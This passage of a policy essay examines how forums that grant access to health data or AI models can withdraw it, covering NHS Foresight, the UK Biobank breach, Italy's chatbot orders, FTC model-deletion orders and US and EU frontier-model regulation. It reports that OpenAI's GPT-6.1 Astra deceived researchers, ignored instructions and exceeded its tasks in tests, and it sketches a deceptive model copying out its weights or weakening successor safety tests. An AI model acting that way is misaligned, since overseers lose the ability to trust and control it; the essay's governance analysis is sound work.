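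All these measures would miss tools that never reach the forum. San Diego could find such tools by comparing its police department's new contracts with the list of approved technologies every month. Someone doing that in January 2026 would have found Flock Nova three months before Axios did.

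## Can access be taken back once it has been given?

San Diego's police lost the use of the licence plate readers within a day because they had to log in to Flock's software for every search. The hypothetical company was in a stronger position when the committee disabled its access to the NHS scans, because it had already trained its tumour detector and no longer needed to log in to anything.

Withdrawal stops whatever depends on the forum's continuing cooperation. Anything the actor already holds is harder to reach.

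| What the actor has | What the forum can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| An account on a live service | Close it the same day | Results the actor has saved |
| A contract | End it or refuse to renew it | Work already done under it |
| Use of data on the forum's computers | Stop all further use | Findings the actor has taken away |
| A downloaded copy of the data | Demand that the actor delete it | Copies nobody has declared |
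| A trained model | Demand deletion, if the law or the contract allows it | Other models built with its help |
| Published weights | Stop the developer distributing them | Every copy that other people have downloaded |

### Foresight

Foresight is an AI model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on records from about 57 million people in England, with names and other direct identifiers removed. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that they used Llama 2, which Meta had released openly.

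The researchers worked inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, which lets approved people analyse records on NHS-controlled computers. When the project was announced in May 2025, NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre, stressed that the model and the data would stay "under strict NHS control".

By early June NHS England had paused a project in which researchers were training an AI model on GP records collected for Covid-19 research. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had written to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The doctors said they had not known the records were being used this way. They asked NHS England to stop using the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator.

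The project did have some approval. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports NHS England's reply that it had signed a data sharing agreement with a consortium of researchers, and that a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of Health Data Research UK, had brought the consortium together. But reviewing the agreement is different from reviewing a plan to train a particular model, and it is much less clear who reviewed the plan.

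In *The Adolescent Health Study*, a fiercely critical post, the privacy campaign group medConfidential argues that the consortium approved its own projects and never took Foresight to NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data. The group quotes an August 2026 preprint by the researchers, which credits one of them with having "coordinated approvals for and access to data". It takes this as an admission of self-approval, but someone who coordinates approvals may be getting them from other people.

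NHS England had the power to stop the project because it ran the environment. The doctors could only object, and NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. It defended the project mostly on security, saying that only approved researchers could use the data and that NHS staff checked results before they left the environment. That is a good answer to the fear of a leak, but the doctors also objected to the purpose, and keeping records secure does not justify using them for something other than what they were collected for. The project's supporters maintained that it was Covid research. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the aim as predicting health outcomes following the pandemic, though medConfidential says the original publicity barely mentioned this limit.

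The Information Commissioner's investigation report does not seem to be public, so its conclusions are hard to establish. According to medConfidential, the Commissioner found that NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, was legally responsible for the data, which removed the basis of the complaint. It says the Commissioner also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. After the pause, other projects from the consortium went to the Advisory Group for Data, and most had to improve their applications. Foresight was apparently not among them. In 2026 the government issued a new direction that allows wider reuse of the Covid GP records, so a future application might face fewer legal obstacles. Foresight was still on hold after the preprint appeared, more than a year after the pause began.

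According to the passage of the preprint that medConfidential quotes, the researchers had trained several versions of the model by the time of the pause, including one on the full dataset. They had made predictions and begun to evaluate them, but had not yet asked to export any results. NHS England therefore had nothing to recall and could stop the work by closing access to its own computers.

The pause still came too late to prevent the use the doctors objected to, because the model had already been trained. NHS England does not appear to have announced whether it will delete the model or let the researchers finish. Meanwhile, nobody outside the project can find out whether Foresight works, which is a loss if it does. The project's early publicity therefore has no checked results to support it, as medConfidential complains in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

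### The UK Biobank breach

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health, genetic and lifestyle data on 500,000 volunteers. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that seemed relevant. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three offered records of individual participants, according to UK Biobank (2026), a report by an oversight committee that the charity's board set up.

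Since 2024 UK Biobank had allowed most researchers to use the data only on its online platform. The platform blocked them from downloading the original files but let them export their results, and nobody checked whether those results files contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases somebody altered the data and exported it this way.

Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026) reports that a government minister told Parliament researchers at three institutions with approved access had leaked the data. In the committee's slightly different account, two of the institutions said the culprit was not a registered researcher but someone using a registered researcher's account, a postgraduate in one case and a temporary employee in the other. The third case remains unexplained. UK Biobank had to rely heavily on what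 the institutions told it.

The records did not include names or addresses, and Alibaba quickly removed the listings. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but this is hard to verify. Its contractor obtained an extract from one of the sellers, so at least one of the offers was genuine.

A month before the breach, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had already pointed to this weakness, saying that the platform seemed not to check outputs at all. UK Biobank was already buying an automated system to check them, partly because NHS England had made such checks a condition of supplying GP records. NHS England's power over access therefore kept the GP records off the platform until it was safer, but did not protect the data already there.

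UK Biobank banned four hospitals in China, and on 23 April, at the government's request, it closed the platform to everyone. It notified 28,582 researchers by email. Analyses stopped midway, and some researchers worried about thesis deadlines and funded projects. Nearly all the researchers had done nothing wrong, but UK Biobank had no quick way to prevent another disguised export while keeping the platform open.

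Closing the platform did not remove the copies researchers had already downloaded. From 2012 to 2024, UK Biobank let researchers download the data to their own computers, on condition that they deleted it when their project ended. About 1,500 institutions had permission to do this, and UK Biobank says about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted the data. The contract gives UK Biobank a right to audit them, but an auditor can easily miss a copy on an old laptop. Some researchers had also accidentally posted participants' data online along with their code. The Next Web reports that an investigation in March found dozens of such leaks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

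UK Biobank has found one way to press the holders of old copies to delete them. In *UKB-RAP*, a message to researchers, chief executive Collins (2026) says that only those who have completed their training, filed their annual reports and deleted data from finished projects will get back onto the platform. This gives a university with ten current projects a strong reason to search its old computers for leftover data, but an institution that has finished its research, or is happy to keep working from its old copy, has much less reason to do so.

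The other new rules mostly concern what leaves the platform. At first, researchers will not be able to download any results. UK Biobank will then check results manually, with limited capacity, and hopes to have an automated check by early 2027. Checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) adds that UK Biobank will vet researchers and institutions more fully, monitor them more actively and punish violations.

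UK Biobank planned to begin reopening in September, but researchers were still asking for a date in mid-September. A staged reopening was under way by December, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

Stricter review of applications would probably not have prevented the breach, since at least two of the people involved never applied. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the case to argue that oversight has to continue for as long as people use the data, alongside the existing review of applications. They also want institutions to answer for what happens to the data after access is granted. That seems right here, because the hospitals were much better placed than UK Biobank to notice staff sharing accounts.

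The government also responded with guidance, publishing the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) on 2 July 2026. It is for organisations that hold human genomic data and receive government funding, and it covers how they should decide who gets access, what security they should apply, and what they should consider when an applicant is outside the UK.

Before the breach, UK Biobank already followed written principles called the Five Safes, which cover whether the data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. To check that outputs were safe, it reviewed the papers that researchers published, but that would not have caught a file exported for sale. The government's guidance will likewise achieve little unless somebody checks how each organisation applies it. The guidance also covers only future access, so it cannot bring back the copies that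 researchers downloaded over twelve years.

### Italy removes two chatbots from its market

Withdrawing a company's access to a market can work faster than recovering data, because one that sells a live service loses customers at once. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

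OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and in April the Garante set conditions for restoring it. OpenAI had to explain clearly how it used data and rely on a valid legal basis for training. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to that use and have false information about them corrected or erased. It also had to ask new users their age and plan a proper system for verifying it. The Garante gave the company until 30 April to meet most of these conditions, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

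That is quick for privacy enforcement, and the order led OpenAI to make some real changes to how it treated people from then on. But OpenAI did not have to retrain its models, so they kept whatever they had learned from Italians' data.

The block was also easy to get around. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block began and then recovered. Use of tools that disguise a person's location rose at the same time. Many individuals could therefore still get access, even though OpenAI had temporarily lost the market.

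The penalty took much longer than the temporary order, which had changed the service within a month. In December 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's return, the Garante fined OpenAI €15m and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

The Garante tried the same approach with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025. It asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

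OpenAI had paying customers in Italy and expected to do business across Europe for years, so it negotiated. DeepSeek's owners denied that they were in the market, so it was hard to bargain with them by threatening to take away their access to it.

DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model ten days before the order. Anyone in Italy could download them and run the model on their own computer, or use it through another company. Running the model at home has some advantages for privacy, since it sends nothing to China. But if the Garante had objected to the model itself, for example because it revealed personal information from its training data, the order could not have removed the copies. Any power to recall a frontier model has the same limit once the weights are public.

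### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and made companies destroy models. It alleged that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders to hand over illegal profits.

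The FTC has used it several times since. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5m and destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its face recognition system and the models developed from them, and tell other companies that held the images or models to delete them too.

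These orders remove the benefit of breaking the rules. A company that only has to delete the data can train a model on records it should not have, delete them when someone complains, and keep the model. In the tumour detector case, the threat of withdrawing access fades once training is over. A rule that could force the company to delete the detector would restore much of that threat.

An NHS committee could not rely on a remedy like the FTC's, which applies to data that a company obtained or kept improperly. The hypothetical company obtained its scans properly and broke its promise about insurers afterwards. Before releasing any scans, the committee should add a contract term requiring the company to delete the detector as well as the data after a serious breach.

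The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a rule of this kind for genetic data. In 2025 it told researchers to treat a generative AI model trained on its controlled human genomic data as derived from that data. They may not keep the model after their project ends or share it with people who lack approval for the data. The NIH made this rule because a model can memorise parts of its training data. UK Biobank's committee has the same worry and sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model to reproduce participants' records.

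The NIH's rule hinders science, because researchers normally share models so that others can check and build on them, and many models would never reveal anything about a participant. It might be better to let researchers share models that pass tests for memorisation, although passing cannot prove that nobody will ever extract a record.

Deletion is also hard to confirm. A model is a file, and a company can copy it in minutes. The company can also train a second model on the first one's answers, which passes on much of what the first model learned without copying any of the original file. A regulator usually has to rely on a sworn statement, backed by penalties if an employee later reveals that it was false.

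A forum may also hesitate to use the power. Suppose 40 hospitals already use the tumour detector when the committee discovers the insurance contract. Deleting the detector overnight could harm patients who had no part in the breach, and the company knows this. A more believable threat would be to give the company six months to retrain its detector without the NHS scans. If those scans were 5% of its training data, the new version might be nearly as good, although it would probably do worse on British patients. Retraining is affordable for a small detector but could be extremely expensive for a large model. Researchers are working on ways to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch, but it is difficult to show that the influence is gone.

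### Keeping the data inside

Access is much easier to withdraw if the data never leaves. In a secure research environment, a researcher logs in to a remote computer and analyses the records there. The system tracks what each person does. To take anything out, the researcher submits a file, and a checker looks for information about individuals, such as a table row showing that only two people in a town have a rare disease. If the researcher breaks the rules, the forum closes the account, and the researcher keeps only the results that passed the check.

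Some systems let researchers analyse records without seeing them. With OpenSAFELY, an English system developed during the pandemic, researchers write their code using invented data. The system then runs the code on real GP records and shows the researchers only the checked results, which leaves them little chance to sell the records.

These environments work only as well as the checks on what leaves them. UK Biobank provided remote computers but did not check what users took out, and a few people listed data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese resale site. NHS England had both remote computers and checks, and when it paused work on Foresight, the model stayed inside the environment.

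AI models make checking much harder. A person can read a table of results in a few minutes, but a large model may contain billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they include a patient's history. Size alone would not raise suspicion either, because many language models take up at least as much space as UK Biobank's tables, which medConfidential puts at about 20 gigabytes. The group argues in its other post that researchers should test models inside the environment and take out only what they learn, for example that a treatment works better for certain patients.

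That suits research but not a company that wants to sell a product. A tumour detector left inside the environment would be of little use unless hospitals could send it new scans. The NHS could run the detector on its own computers and pay the company for each scan it reads. The committee could then switch the detector off as quickly as San Diego switched off its plate readers, and the company could not take the model to an insurer.

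The NHS would have to pay for the computers and keep them running, and a fault could affect every hospital at once. The company might also refuse the terms. Access would be worth less to it because it could not sell the same detector abroad, and it might prefer to buy foreign scans and train a model it fully controls. A committee that insists on keeping everything inside the NHS can therefore withdraw access more effectively from the companies that accept, but fewer companies will probably accept.

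## Could such a forum govern the most capable AI models?

The NHS could set terms for the tumour detector because it held scans that the company wanted. A frontier developer does not depend on a public body in this way. It has already collected its training data, it owns or rents its data centres, and it sells its models around the world. To have power over such a developer, a forum would have to control something else, such as the chips that run the model or permission to sell it.

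As of December 2026, no independent body has power over access to the most capable AI models in the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. The US government sometimes intervenes, mostly without a law that sets out how. In the EU, the European Commission can order a model off the market, but it does not appear to have done so yet.

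### OpenAI judges its own model

A developer can be a strict judge of its own work. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

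OpenAI gave up a product it had been preparing to sell, but it had other new models on the market. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with nothing else to sell, or with a rival about to overtake it, would find the same decision much harder.

OpenAI was also both the actor and the forum. It set the standard and judged the result, and no outside body was responsible for overruling it if it decided to release the model anyway. A developer's interests can differ from the public's even when its safety team is honest and competent. Suppose a release would earn the developer $500m and benefit its customers by another $300m, but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100bn of damage. If the developer would have to pay for only $10bn of the damage, its expected loss is $100m, so it gains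 by releasing the model. But the expected damage to everyone is $1bn, more than the $800m of total benefits.

### Requests that are hard to refuse

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

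OpenAI could in theory have refused. But at the time, two of Anthropic's models were still shut down under the Commerce Department's export order, so OpenAI had a recent example of what the government could do to a developer.

By July the government was also deciding which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had previously made that choice themselves. The White House called the arrangement voluntary. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a repost of a CNBC report, includes an official's denial that the government approves companies' releases. The denial may be accurate if it refers only to general release, but choosing the first customers is still a form of power over access.

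The administration then finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August, based on an executive order of 2 June. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation. According to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), companies can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its public release, and the framework includes a classified threshold.

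CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the White House had let large developers preview it but had largely left out open-source developers. Officials have a good reason to hide some tests, since a developer could train its model to pass them. But a small company cannot prepare for a review whose rules it has never seen, and the public cannot tell whether the government is asking good questions.

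### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

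The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee of its board to review whether it is complying.

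The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord could supply the first two of the three stages of accountability, because an auditor can learn things that outsiders can't and judge whether the controls are good enough. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December, receive the first report in 2028 and still have met its deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

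The board committee is the part of the accord that comes closest to the third stage, since a company's board can delay a product or dismiss a chief executive. But a board normally looks after the company's interests, and in the example above the company benefited from a release that was bad for everyone collectively. The government could also punish a company that broke its promise, but it would have to use a power from outside the accord, as it did with the export order. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

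### Proposals for a body that can say no

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises that draft in detail.

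Other designs come from outside Congress. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* examines Hassabis's proposal. Three academics, Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas, would rely on expert review boards like those that approve medical research, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026).

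| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Before or after release | Appeal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Federal government | Assessments by independent verifiers | No licence needed, but the government can block a dangerous model | Probably federal court | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Federal government | Assessments by independent verifiers | Before: every covered model needs approval | Probably federal court | Introduced in the Senate |
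| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use or release, with emergency orders to halt | Probably federal court | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The department's own case against the model | When the department goes to court | Higher court | Leaked; Anthropic promised revisions |
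| FINRA-style body | Industry-funded standards body | Its own tests for cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities | Up to 30 days before | Undecided | The White House was reviewing a version in July |
| Review boards | Panels of experts | Ethical principles and earlier decisions | Probably before, as in medical research | Not known | Academic paper |

The three bills are marked "probably" because federal courts can normally review an agency's final decision, whether or not a bill creates a separate appeal.

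None of the bills is close to passing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

FRONTIER has already lost some Republican support. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). That version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, while Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The SAFE AI Act began as an outline that two Democrats and a Republican published in November (Office of Rep.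 Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). By early December, it was the only bipartisan proposal of the three.

Senate leaders were negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and had not published any text.

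#### Who has to prove what

MONITOR and Anthropic's draft differ most on what happens when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. A regulator that requires the developer to show the model is safe would refuse it, while a court that requires the government to show the model is probably dangerous would allow it.

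Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case of its own, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how much a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This is a serious flaw, because a judge who has to weigh only the harm of blocking a model will probably be more likely to leave a dangerous one available.

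The idea behind the draft is reasonable. In June the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models without publishing its reasons, whereas a court would have heard both sides first, and judges can act within days in an emergency. But the draft would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so it could leave fewer ways to stop a dangerous model than exist now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

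MONITOR puts the burden on the developer, as drug regulation does. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would have the advantage of written rules, which the current requests lack.

#### Who gathers the evidence

Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would not require them to meet any standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". FRONTIER and MONITOR also rely on outside organisations, so both would need rules on who chooses and pays those organisations.

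The SAFE AI Act avoids that market by putting government evaluators inside the companies. They would see a model before the developer used it, without having to ask for access each time. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote MONITOR, had called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The government would need to rotate evaluators between companies to keep them independent.

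The SAFE AI Act's bigger problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in March 2027, developers would not face most of the rules until September 2028.

A FINRA-style body could probably start sooner, because companies would join voluntarily at first. Review would become a condition of selling models in the US only after the process had been shown to work. Until then the body would be advisory, because a developer could refuse to take part or ignore a bad result. FINRA, by contrast, has power because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it.

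The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three technology policy specialists, compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that no AI company's money fund the standards that define a safe model, and that industry fund shared testing tools instead. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members, though critics worry that the public members' interests change over time.

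Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas address a different problem, that legislators cannot list the dangers of future models in advance. They would keep the EU AI Act's risk tiers but have boards assign each AI system to a tier and build up precedents. The boards would also have to consider everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but precedents help only when later cases resemble earlier ones. With only a few frontier developers, a board would have few decisions to draw on, and a decision about last year's chatbot might be a poor guide to an agent that works alone for a week. Research ethics boards are also an uncertain example to follow, since decades of studies have not established how well they protect people.

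### The EU can order a recall

The EU already has the power to regulate general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, while American legislators are still debating such a power. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

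The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an interface or access to the model's source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a risk.

If the Commission finds a problem, it may first open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer to fix it and the Commission can make that offer binding. Otherwise the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

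The Commission therefore has all three stages on paper. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of it restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Four months is too short to conclude that it never will, and the threat of such action may already be affecting how developers behave. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before putting a model on sale, so the Commission may discover a danger only after millions of people have used the model.

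The Commission would probably have more leverage than Italy's privacy regulator had, because a developer that left the EU market would lose customers in 27 countries. But the Commission would still have difficulty with a developer like DeepSeek, whose owners said they did not operate in Italy.

### What a gate at release misses

Every frontier developer can use a new model internally before selling it. The model might write most of the developer's code, run experiments or manage its computers for months while customers still use an older one. METR credited AI with much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. A model that deceives its operators could do serious damage during this internal use, for example by copying its weights to an outside server or weakening the safety tests for its successor.

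OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 illustrates the gap. OpenAI kept the model from customers, but cancelling a release does not by itself stop a company's own staff from using a model. A regulator that controlled only releases would have had nothing to decide, because OpenAI was no longer seeking to sell the model. The EU's power has a similar weakness, since the AI Act applies to models on the market and generally does not cover earlier research and testing. If developers find release rules burdensome, they might keep their best models internal for longer, so strict rules could widen the gap.

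Nobody can recall published weights, so a forum has to decide about them before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model. It could require stricter tests for open-weight models than for models that a developer can switch off. But those tests would burden open-source developers, who often have less money and whose models other researchers can study freely.

A developer can also release a model in one country and not another. Suppose it earns $30bn a year, including $600m from one small country. The developer will leave if that country demands changes that would cost $1bn, but it will comply if a market worth $15bn makes the same demand. The United States and the EU can therefore set terms for most companies, while a small country would do better to join with others. The US government has further leverage over American developers because their staff and many of their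 data centres are in the US. It has much less leverage over a Chinese company with few American customers.

Even a forum with worldwide authority would need people who could judge the models. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Tests become useless when every model passes them, and a certificate may be out of date once the model is updated. In either case, a regulator's approval could give customers more confidence than the tests justify.

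A forum could start with a few specific questions, such as whether a model can help make a biological weapon or break out of a restricted computer system. Examiners would still disagree about some answers, but much less than about whether the model is "safe" in general.

### Moving the gate earlier

Most of these gaps come from making the decision at release, so several proposals would make it earlier. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a developer used a model internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research.

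Evaluators would have to define internal use carefully. A developer has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a rule against running it without approval would prevent this testing. The rule could instead allow the developer to test a new model in a sealed environment but require permission before connecting it to the company's code or the internet.

A forum could act earlier still and require permission for large training runs. Refusing permission would stop a dangerous model from being created, so nobody could steal or leak it. But before training a model, a developer can only predict what it will be able to do. A committee would have even less to examine than the NHS committee, which had a plan and a prototype. It would mainly judge the developer's security, past conduct and plan for stopping if tests went badly.

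Computing power may be the best substitute for the hospital's scans. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and large data centres are hard to hide. After training, the developer still needs computing power to run the model. A government that could suspend a developer's use of data centres would therefore keep its leverage, whereas the NHS committee lost most of its leverage once the company had trained the detector.

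The leverage would weaken as training became more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A rule that covered only training runs above 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would then no longer cover a model of that ability. Lowering the limit each year would fix this, but the rule would gradually extend to universities and small companies. Control over chips also gives a lot of power to whichever government has it, so published reasons and appeals would be at least as necessary.

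Congress is also considering a power that applies after release. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown order would work well on a service the developer runs, and could also stop internal use if the law covered it. It could not stop people from running weights they had already downloaded. Officials would also have to notice the emergency in time.

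### The case against licensing

Critics of licensing worry most about delay. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a 30-day wait takes up a third of the time before the next model replaces it. Delay can be dangerous when a model is good at finding security flaws, because defenders need it before attackers get something similar. Delay does less harm if the forum tests the model while the developer is still preparing the launch, and the first trusted customers can include the people who repair important software.

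Licensing may also protect the largest companies from competition. If approval costs $5m, a developer with revenue of $10bn spends 0.05% of it, while one with revenue of $50m spends 10%. Large companies also have staff who know the regulators, and they may support strict rules partly because their rivals would struggle to follow them. The original FRONTIER Act tried to limit this by making the requirements depend on the size of the developer. That is fair to small companies, but they can sometimes build dangerous models too, so the forum should consider what a model can do as well as the size of its developer.

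A government could also use licences to reward its friends, and this is harder to prevent now that American presidents have more control over agencies. A licensing law should therefore limit the grounds on which officials can block a model.

These objections are less persuasive because developers already can't release whatever they like. The US government has delayed access to a model, approved customers one by one and shown its testing rules to large companies first. Licensing under a published law would add some costs, but developers without political connections would at least know what they had to prove and where they could appeal.
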